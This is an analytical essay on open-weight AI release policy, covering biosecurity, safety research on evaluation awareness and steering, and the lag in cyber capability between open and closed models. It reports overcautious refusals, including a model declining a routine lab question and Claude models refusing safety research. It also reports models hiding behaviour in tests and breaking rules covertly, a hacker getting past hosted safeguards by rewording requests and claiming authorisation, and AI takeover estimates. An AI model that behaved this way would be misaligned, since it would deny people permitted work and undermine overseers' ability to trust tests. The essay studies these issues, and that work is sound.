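Stricter treatment of open weights does have a downside for medicine. Dawn Bloxwich, who leads a Google DeepMind team that investigates misuse, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is "also used to create an antidote or a vaccine." A filter that blocks this information to prevent weapons development may therefore also block work on antidotes and vaccines.

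Some researchers already find hosted models frustrating. In the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a scientist asked several models about a technique for preparing patients' samples for genetic testing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open models answered, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose answer cost five cents. An expert scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5.

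This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of which model is best at biology. It is still a good example of why scientists want open models that they can rely on to answer. But the models that helped were already public, as in Hugging Face's investigation, so the example doesn't show that scientists need the weights of a more dangerous model.

Many defensive uses don't need a general model at the frontier. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline, according to Homeland Security Newswire. That would suit a hospital that wants to keep patient data in-house or a field laboratory with a poor internet connection. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, a family of models trained on genomes, to create 16 viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Such viruses might one day help treat antibiotic-resistant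 infections.

Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model trained on biological data could design toxins. A threshold based only on general ability could miss such a model, so developers need to test specialised models for the specific harm they might enable. A model's weights are not safe to publish just because it is small or useful for vaccines.

For work that does need the best general models, trusted access looks more promising in biology than in computer security. There are far fewer vaccine developers than organisations that need to protect their computers, and most vaccine developers work at companies or institutes that a provider can check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run trusted access programmes. The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans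 to give the lab access to Gemini and more specialised scientific models.

Trusted access could still leave out a small laboratory in a poor country, as it leaves out small hospitals in computer security. Existing open models can help such a laboratory read the literature and plan its work. Whether a more capable model would help depends on what is holding the laboratory back. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and for preparing hospitals, and a model can't make up for a lack of vaccine factories or masks.

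## Do safety researchers need open weights at the frontier?

Unlike a vaccine laboratory, which uses an AI model as a tool, safety researchers study the model itself. They may test, for example, whether it behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, and some of this work can't be done through an app or programming interface. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists such research, including some by the institute's own Model Transparency team, among the benefits of open weights. The institute tests some closed models before their release, which gives it better access than most outsiders have, but it still uses open models.

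A stricter threshold for open weights could do more harm than it prevents if researchers need the weights of the most capable models to make AI safe. But it would hinder their work little if a smaller or older model served them just as well.

### What researchers can do with weights

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A hosted service normally returns only the model's answer, but someone with the weights can read and change the activations while the model runs.

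A common way to change them is steering. A researcher runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as conversations that look like tests and ordinary conversations with users. The average activations for the first set minus the average for the second give a steering vector, c. The researcher then adds a multiple of that vector to the model's activations, a:

a + α × c

A positive α makes the model act more as if it were in a test, and a negative α less so. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether the model has recognised a test.

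Weights also let researchers retrain a model however they like. They can train it to misbehave in a particular way, then check whether a safety method detects or removes the behavior. A company that offers fine-tuning of a hosted model might well reject the data needed for this.

Finally, open weights let other people repeat an experiment on the same model. A hosted model may change or disappear before anyone tries. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. It makes exceptions for showing that some system can do a task at all, and for studying how chatbots affect the people who use them.

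Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the institute, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. They published their code, data and trained models, so anyone can check their results. But Tse and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat a model's original training from the weights alone, because that also requires the developer's data and code.

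### Two experiments on models that recognise tests

Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better in tests than in real use. This makes safety tests less reliable, because a model that passes could still be dangerous after release.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes an attempt to stop models from behaving differently when they are tested. The researchers trained Llama Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model, to write Python type hints during tests but leave them out in real use. Type hints are labels that show what kind of data code expects, so they were a harmless substitute for behavior that a model might hide. When the researchers added a steering vector during a test, the model left out the type hints, as it would in real use.

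This experiment needed weights twice, first to train the model and then to steer it. Its weakness is that the researchers had trained the habit into the model themselves and knew what to look for. A model that learned to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it might not respond to steering the same way.

The second experiment checked a method Anthropic had used on its own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic had steered them to be less aware of being tested and found that some kinds of bad behaviour increased. The Model Transparency team tried the same approach on Z.ai's GLM-5, one of the larger open-weight models, in a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone. For comparison, the team also made steering vectors from pairs of texts unrelated to tests, such as texts about where books are placed.

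Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the work, that the unrelated vectors changed how often GLM-5 resorted to blackmail just as much as the intended ones did. If so, a change in behaviour after steering is poor evidence that the model had been behaving well because it recognised a test, since disturbing its activations in an irrelevant direction might have had the same effect.

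Anthropic's conclusions about Claude could still be right, since Claude and GLM-5 are different models. But the experiment is the kind of outside check that supporters of open weights have in mind, because researchers found a possible flaw in a safety method without needing permission from the company that used it.

### Did these studies need the most capable models?

The type-hint experiment didn't need open weights at the frontier. It used a model with 49 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest open ones, and the researchers could train it to have the behaviour they wanted to study.

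Many recent studies use small models too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026) tested its method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Kimi K3 has 57 times as many parameters as the largest model in either study.

In both papers, the researchers also used OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.4 to judge the results. They wanted a strong model for this but didn't need access to its internals.

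A reader of *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, found little sign that safety researchers were using the weights of DeepSeek's large models, R1 and V3. The researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, including a small one that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The reader concluded that publishing the best small model matters more for safety research than publishing the best model of any size.

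This may underestimate how useful large models are to safety researchers. Casper and colleagues cite two projects as examples of independent safety research that R1 made possible. Another commenter on the post expected researchers to use larger models as the tools improved. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the common steering programs don't yet handle very large models split across many chips. Academics also have trouble paying for those chips. Researchers may therefore use small models because they have no practical alternative, in which case their choices don't show that small models are good enough.

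### Do findings carry over from smaller models?

*Position* (2025) argues that they often do. It proposes that AI companies publish small "analog" versions of their closed models, so that outsiders can develop safety methods on them and the companies can apply those methods to the full versions. In one experiment it cites, researchers made steering vectors on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and transferred them to much larger ones. Across seven kinds of behaviour, including refusal, flattery and hidden backdoors, the transferred vectors usually came within 5 to 10% of the success rate of vectors made on the large model.

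Evaluation awareness also seems to change predictably with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes on 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and found that evaluation awareness follows a power law. A researcher could use this law to estimate evaluation awareness in a larger model, although the estimate becomes less reliable the further the model is beyond 70 billion parameters.

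A probe can also detect that a model distinguishes tests from real use without showing that the model acts on the difference. Whether it does may depend on its other abilities or on how its developer trained it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave, and most models almost never mentioned that they might be in a test. By contrast, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated about being tested in their written reasoning.

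The strongest models may also recognise more tests than their output shows. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's activations 6.5% of the time, but the model's output mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. Researchers who study only small models could miss how large this problem has become.

The best evidence against relying on substitutes comes from UK AISI, which reported in July 2026 that every model in one of its analyses sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, and the institute thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal. A model from one company, whether small or large, may therefore be a poor guide to a large model from another. Publishing a frontier model's weights lets researchers study that model, but they would still have to guess about Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

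### How far behind would researchers fall?

UK AISI estimates that the best open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability. If the gap is similar for the behaviours that safety researchers study, most of their work can probably tolerate the delay. A method for detecting hidden behaviours will rarely become useless because a better model has come out. The delay matters more for behaviours that first appear in the newest models, since outsiders can't start work on them until an open model has them too.

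However, a stricter capability threshold would stop open releases at a fixed level of ability while closed models kept improving, so researchers who rely on open weights would fall further behind over time. If the best open model was four to seven months behind when it reached the threshold, it would be 16 to 19 months behind a year later. The research argument for open weights therefore gets stronger the longer a threshold stays in place.

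Developers could limit the damage by publishing a capable model trained on filtered data, since someone who studies deception doesn't need a model trained on virology. Filtering would help less if the dangerous ability is hacking, or if it is deception, which researchers need the model to be capable of.

### Giving researchers access to closed models

A developer can also let outsiders study a closed model without releasing its weights. These researchers might use an interface that exposes activations, work in a secure room, or join the company temporarily as evaluators with access similar to that of its staff.

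| | Ordinary hosted access | Special access to a closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and change activations | No | If the developer allows it | Yes |
| Retrain the model | Sometimes, within limits | If the developer allows it | Yes |
| Repeat the experiment years later | Only if the developer keeps that version | Only if the developer keeps that version | Yes |
| Let others check the work | They can compare answers | Only people the developer admits | Anyone with the hardware |
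| Study the leading closed models | From the outside | Yes | No |

The last row is a serious problem for the argument that safety research requires open weights. The most capable models are closed. Even if every Chinese company published its best weights, independent researchers would still need to examine the internals of Claude and ChatGPT.

Special access to closed models has already produced useful research. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited o3's written reasoning to see whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate at which o3 secretly broke the rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Outsiders can't make these edits through a normal interface, but Apollo could make them without OpenAI publishing the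 weights.

Researchers with special access can also publish results that a company may not like. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether several models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They reported that this version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes because they objected to its direction. These refusals are awkward for Anthropic, which presents itself as a leader in safety.

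*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI needs independent auditors, like those in many other industries, who examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can trust. Outsiders could then verify a company's safety claims without making its secrets public. Auditing works well for questions that somebody has already thought to ask, but less well for exploratory research, where a student might try an odd idea that no auditor would have put on a checklist.

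### Where special access falls short

The main weakness of special access is that developers control it. Apollo Research says that companies give it voluntarily and only to some evaluators. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate," and those members mostly decide when that is. A researcher who expects to need access again has a reason to soften what he publishes, even if nobody asks him to.

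Access is often too shallow as well. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, says outside evaluators already face significant limits on what they can see. Apollo Research wants companies to give evaluators at least the model's full written reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and a version with fewer safeguards. Apollo also thinks outside evaluators should be able to steer a company's models to make them less aware of tests if the company does this itself. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from these rules, but the o3 experiment is a good example of what evaluators can learn with more access.

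Apollo thinks companies could give researchers special access without exposing their secrets, for instance in isolated computing environments, though it leaves the technical details for later. Governments could also require such access as a condition of buying a model or allowing its sale. Special access could then cover most of the research that needs the latest models, and everyone else could use older open weights. Today outsiders have no general right to special access, so a stricter threshold for open weights would hinder safety research more than necessary.

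Even a generous programme giving 50 laboratories secure access wouldn't replace open models that thousands of students can experiment on. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research," including his own at Cornell, but he also says that academics support them partly out of self-interest, and discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. But students mostly need models they can afford to run, and a threshold at the frontier wouldn't take away the ones they already have.

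### Could research benefits outweigh the deaths from misuse?

The LessWrong post makes the most ambitious safety-research argument for open weights, applying it even to models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author guesses that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic as bad as covid-19. He still thinks the benefits are probably larger, because open weights help outsiders work on preventing AI systems from escaping human control and make the public more aware of the danger.

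The argument depends on how bad he expects the later danger to be. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from that and other AI risks at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of the eight billion people alive. Publishing the weights for a year would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced the later danger by one part in 16,000.

The required benefit seems small, but nobody can measure an effect of that size or even be sure of its direction. The author says open weights could also increase the later danger by helping outsiders build more capable AI. If that effect were even slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, publication would cause deaths both now and later. People who think a takeover is much less likely than 30% would need to expect a larger benefit from the research.

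Despite his estimate, the author says he wouldn't campaign for such releases, and that a company making one on its own would be acting aggressively. He thinks the benefits would be "substantially lower" if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can speed up AI research by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. So even someone who values safety research very highly would eventually want to withhold weights because of what a model can do.

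### Does broad access make safeguards easier to develop?

Microsoft's open letter says open weights let a broad community of researchers and developers work on safeguards. In Anthropic's post, Amodei says open weights don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and he thinks they are at least as likely to make them harder to develop.

The letter is right that open weights make many safeguards easier to study. The two steering experiments relied on open weights, as did much of the research on filtering dangerous material out of training data. If the GLM-5 result holds up, it may also stop developers from trusting a test that doesn't work as they think.

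But research on open weights may protect users of closed models the most. A developer that hosts its model can use a probe to monitor every conversation for signs of deception, while anyone running an open model can leave the probe out.

The same research can help attackers. If adding a steering vector makes a model refuse more requests, subtracting it can make the model refuse fewer, and anyone with the weights can do either. Amodei doesn't make this argument in his post. He supports his doubts with an example about defence against biological weapons, which has little to do with developing safeguards for models.

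The testing Amodei wants before release can show how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards survive tampering, but not what thousands of researchers would discover with the weights over the next two years. A better guide would be a record of which safety findings depended on open weights, how large the models were, and whether developers used the findings. Judging by these studies, researchers have good reason to want capable open models but have rarely needed the most capable one.

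## Does gradual open release help society adapt?

The last argument for equal thresholds is that people adapt to a technology by living with it. If developers regularly publish slightly stronger open models, hospitals and software companies discover their own weaknesses while attackers' tools are still fairly poor, and more people learn to use AI for defence. Society may face a much larger jump if developers keep their best weights private until somebody leaks or publishes a far stronger model.

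Gradual open release could help society adapt in three ways. People learn from ordinary use what a model can do and where it fails. They get warning from small harms before large ones happen. The gradual pace also gives them time to prepare. But a hosted release offers each of these benefits to some extent, and the developer can reverse it, so the argument supports equal thresholds only if open weights add something important.

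### From GPT-2 to gradual deployment

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then researchers had studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI didn't fully control the timing, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August.

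Lambert, in Interconnects, counts GPT-2 among several false alarms about open models. He thinks disinformation was limited by things other than the supply of fluent text. He may well be right, but if GPT-2 was never very dangerous, its release is little evidence of how well staged release works for a model that is. The case does show that developers can overestimate a danger, and that one developer can delay access only until another catches up.

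Lambert's other example, open image models, is less encouraging. He says they passed a first red line some time ago because they let people make fake sexual images of real people. Society has had years of exposure to these models, and the abuse continues.

The later case for gradual deployment was mostly about hosted models. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020 and did not release the weights. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing steadily stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adjust. OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-4, which it launched that year. Someone can therefore accept Altman's argument and still want a stricter threshold for open weights.

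### Learning from ordinary use

Hosted products already give the public plenty of exposure to AI, and their users quickly notice new abilities and faults. When an update goes wrong, as one to GPT-4o did, the company can restore the old version.

Open weights let people see how a model behaves when someone alters it and discuss its faults without relying on what a company chooses to disclose. Lambert similarly thinks that, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to so few partners, open models close to its level make it easier for everyone else to judge the danger.

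Gradual open release also gives defenders practice. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that security researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models, even ones weaker than the best hosted models. This suggests that defenders can learn a lot from models behind the frontier. A team that builds a scanner around GLM-5.2 can later connect it to a stronger model, and will already know how to check the results.

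### Warnings from small harms

Astral Codex Ten makes the best case for waiting until small harms occur. Its author thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one begins. He expects criminals to use open models for hacks that cost billions of dollars, and governments to then panic and ban such models. He doesn't expect hacking to bring down the internet, because governments would act long before that.

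He extends the argument to biological weapons. Most biological attacks by non-state groups have killed nobody. Before AI makes such attacks 1,000 times as effective, he says, it will make them twice as effective, and an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act. He therefore prefers to save political effort for the danger of a superintelligent AI takeover, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond.

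The weak point, which he acknowledges, is that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes six months to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous. The chance of any attempt in those six months is only about 22%. He thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent. At two a year, the chance would rise to about 63%, leaving a 37% chance of no warning. The assumed rates and the six-month period are invented, and the calculation treats every attempt as a warning, although investigators might not find out that the attacker had used a private model.

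A ban imposed after a warning would also leave attackers with the current model, since it could stop only the next open release. So waiting for a warning makes sense only if society can live with that model permanently. This is more plausible for hacking, where people can repair the flaws, than for biological weapons, where defences take a long time to build. The author doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run, so his argument is about when to restrict them.

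Hosted models produce warnings too. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. According to OALABS, the research group that studied the case, he often gave only vague instructions and let the model work out the rest. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and said he had authorisation.

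This case reflects badly on hosted safeguards, and investigators learned about it from files he had left on a hacked computer. But people did learn from it that a hacker with little skill could now do serious damage, and both companies could change their safeguards in response. Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine, where no company could intervene.

A warning doesn't always require harm, either. UK AISI says the test results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose weights had not been published, prompted international warnings about cyberattacks in 2026. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare.

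### How long do defenders have?

The third mechanism, time to prepare, depends on the open-weight lag, which is how long it takes for a capability of the best closed model to appear in an open one. In July 2026, UK AISI published a detailed measurement of this lag for cyber abilities. It compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

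The first comparison used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. UK AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

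UK AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with earlier ones. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When UK AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

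The second comparison used a simulated attack called "The Last Ones." The model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and was not among the best at cyber tasks even when it was released.

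UK AISI puts the lag of open models at 4 to 7 months. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper at the prices their developers advertised.

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-million-token run of the network attack | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same run | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
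| A narrow task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

When a capability reaches open models, attackers may get it without monitoring and at a much lower price. On the narrow tasks, DeepSeek's price was about 1/45 of Opus 4.5's. But a cheaper run of the network attack is of little use if the model stalls early. UK AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

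The study has other limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI gives more weight to the 70 tasks than to the network attacks, of which it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results cover only hacking, and UK AISI says they don't predict whether open models will match the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

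### Kimi K3 and later measurements

Kimi K3 was an early test of that. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model a week after Moonshot released it in July, before its weights were public. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

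The lag depends on which of these results matters more. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. About three months later, an open-weight developer had a model, Kimi K3, that could sometimes complete it, though much less reliably than Mythos Preview. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would succeed at least once 65% of the time, although on a real network the failures might alert somebody.

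Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. It failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they didn't estimate a lag in months.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took Kimi K3's failure as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat." But a month after Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building complete exploits in Anthropic's tests, according to Kumari. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 weren't given identical tests, but the jump between them is hard to describe as gradual.

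Other estimates of the lag are similar to UK AISI's. For hacking, CAISI's (2026) comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies four months, and Barry gives six to seven for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Meanwhile, closed frontier models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models took over the network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network again had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier than intended.

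Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He expects open models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months.

### An equal threshold could remove the lag

Defenders get this time only because open models trail closed ones. If the developer of the best closed model published its weights on the first day, there would be no lag. Equal thresholds would allow this, which is a problem for anyone who supports them on the grounds that society needs time to adapt.

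Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a new capability after it first appears in any model, and that attackers get it in an open model after a lag of L months. If D is longer than L, society is exposed for

D − L

months. With invented values of 12 months for D and 5 for L, society is exposed for seven months. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, L is zero and society is exposed for all 12.

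Supporters of open release can fairly reply that publication also shortens the preparation time, D, because far more people can study the model and use it for defence. In this example, however, immediate publication would have to cut D from 12 months to less than seven for society to be better off. It would also have to do so for defenders who could not have got the same help from a hosted model.

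Under equal thresholds, developers may publish the weights of any model they are allowed to host, but they do not have to. Anthropic and OpenAI could still keep their best weights private for commercial reasons, and open models would then continue to lag unless an open developer such as Z.ai or Moonshot caught up. But the time society has to prepare would depend on business decisions and competitors' progress, and no safety rule would protect it.

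Even some defenders of open models value the delay. In his April article opposing restrictions on open weights, Lambert called a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing." He thought it balanced safety against a useful supply of open models. Three months later, UK AISI measured a lag that was mostly below that range. Astral Codex Ten also relies on the delay. It expects closed models to lead by about six months, giving people time to prepare if open models become dangerous.

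Neither writer proposes a stricter capability threshold. Lambert opposes a general ban and wants concerns about open models to stay specific, though he admits that hacking ability might make some releases "morally grey." But both writers are comfortable with open models largely because the most capable models are closed.

Under a permanent ceiling on open models, the gap between open and hosted models would grow until a leak or a foreign release closed it suddenly, which is the shock that supporters of gradual release want to avoid. A delay would avoid this better. If developers published each model's weights some months after the hosted version, the public would still get steadily stronger open models, but the most capable model a developer could publish at any time would be weaker than the most capable one it could host. The adaptation argument is therefore a good reason not to freeze open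 models at one level, but it gives little support to releasing weights at the same time as the hosted version.

### Is the lag long enough?

Patching gives the best evidence on how much defenders can do in a few months. In April, Lambert asked how much people could clean up with private access to a model like Mythos. Anthropic's count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software partly answers this. Between late May and early November, about as long as the lag, maintainers patched 532 of those flaws, while Anthropic reported nearly 3,500 more.

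At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws. The estimate is rough, and maintainers may get faster. Still, the lag would have to be several times longer for them to finish before a comparable open model arrived.

Institutions often adapt more slowly than open models catch up with closed ones. The new American rules on synthetic DNA take full effect 11 months after their announcement, which is longer than any recent estimate of the lag between closed and open models. A company that reviews its risks once a year could miss an entire cycle of closed and then open releases, and the NCSC tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

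The lag is still useful, because defenders don't have to fix everything before it ends. The NCSC advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, use passkeys, keep tested backups, and replace exposed systems that they can't patch. These steps protect against many attacks, including ones that use flaws nobody has found yet, and taking them now will also leave organisations better prepared for later models. The NCSC also wants organisations to install patches within hours, which many will find much harder.

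Uren thinks policymakers should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle." If he is right, a threshold can at most delay criminals' access. But he also calls the necessary security improvements "a heavy lift," and people need time to make them, so a delay of a few months could help a lot.

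### Z.ai's two-week delay

Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks to test the model. In a statement quoted by traeai, it called this "a staged approach to release" and acknowledged the model's "clear dual-use risks."

Z.ai had good reason to be careful, since it wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected." It had built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was already public, and all the improvement came from further training. Within two months, that training more than doubled the score on ExploitBench. Gradual releases therefore don't guarantee gradual increases in ability. Anyone with enough computing power and a good training method could also try to improve GLM-5.2's weights in the same way, so a release that looks like a small step may later prove to be a larger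 one.

Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as arriving about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two-week delay added only about a tenth to that lag, and it left little time to write patches, let alone install them.

The delay had some value because defenders learned that a stronger open model was coming, and Z.ai could still change its mind if its partners found something alarming. But Z.ai had announced the length of the delay before the partners tested the model, and it planned to use the time partly to strengthen safeguards that Anthropic later got past with simple techniques.

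The staged release also had a gap. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while the main model's weights were still unpublished. People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing whose model it was. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build their cheap browser attack.

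The same article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Those two companies can keep the requirement as long as they think necessary and drop it once defenders have caught up, whereas Z.ai had to decide within two weeks.
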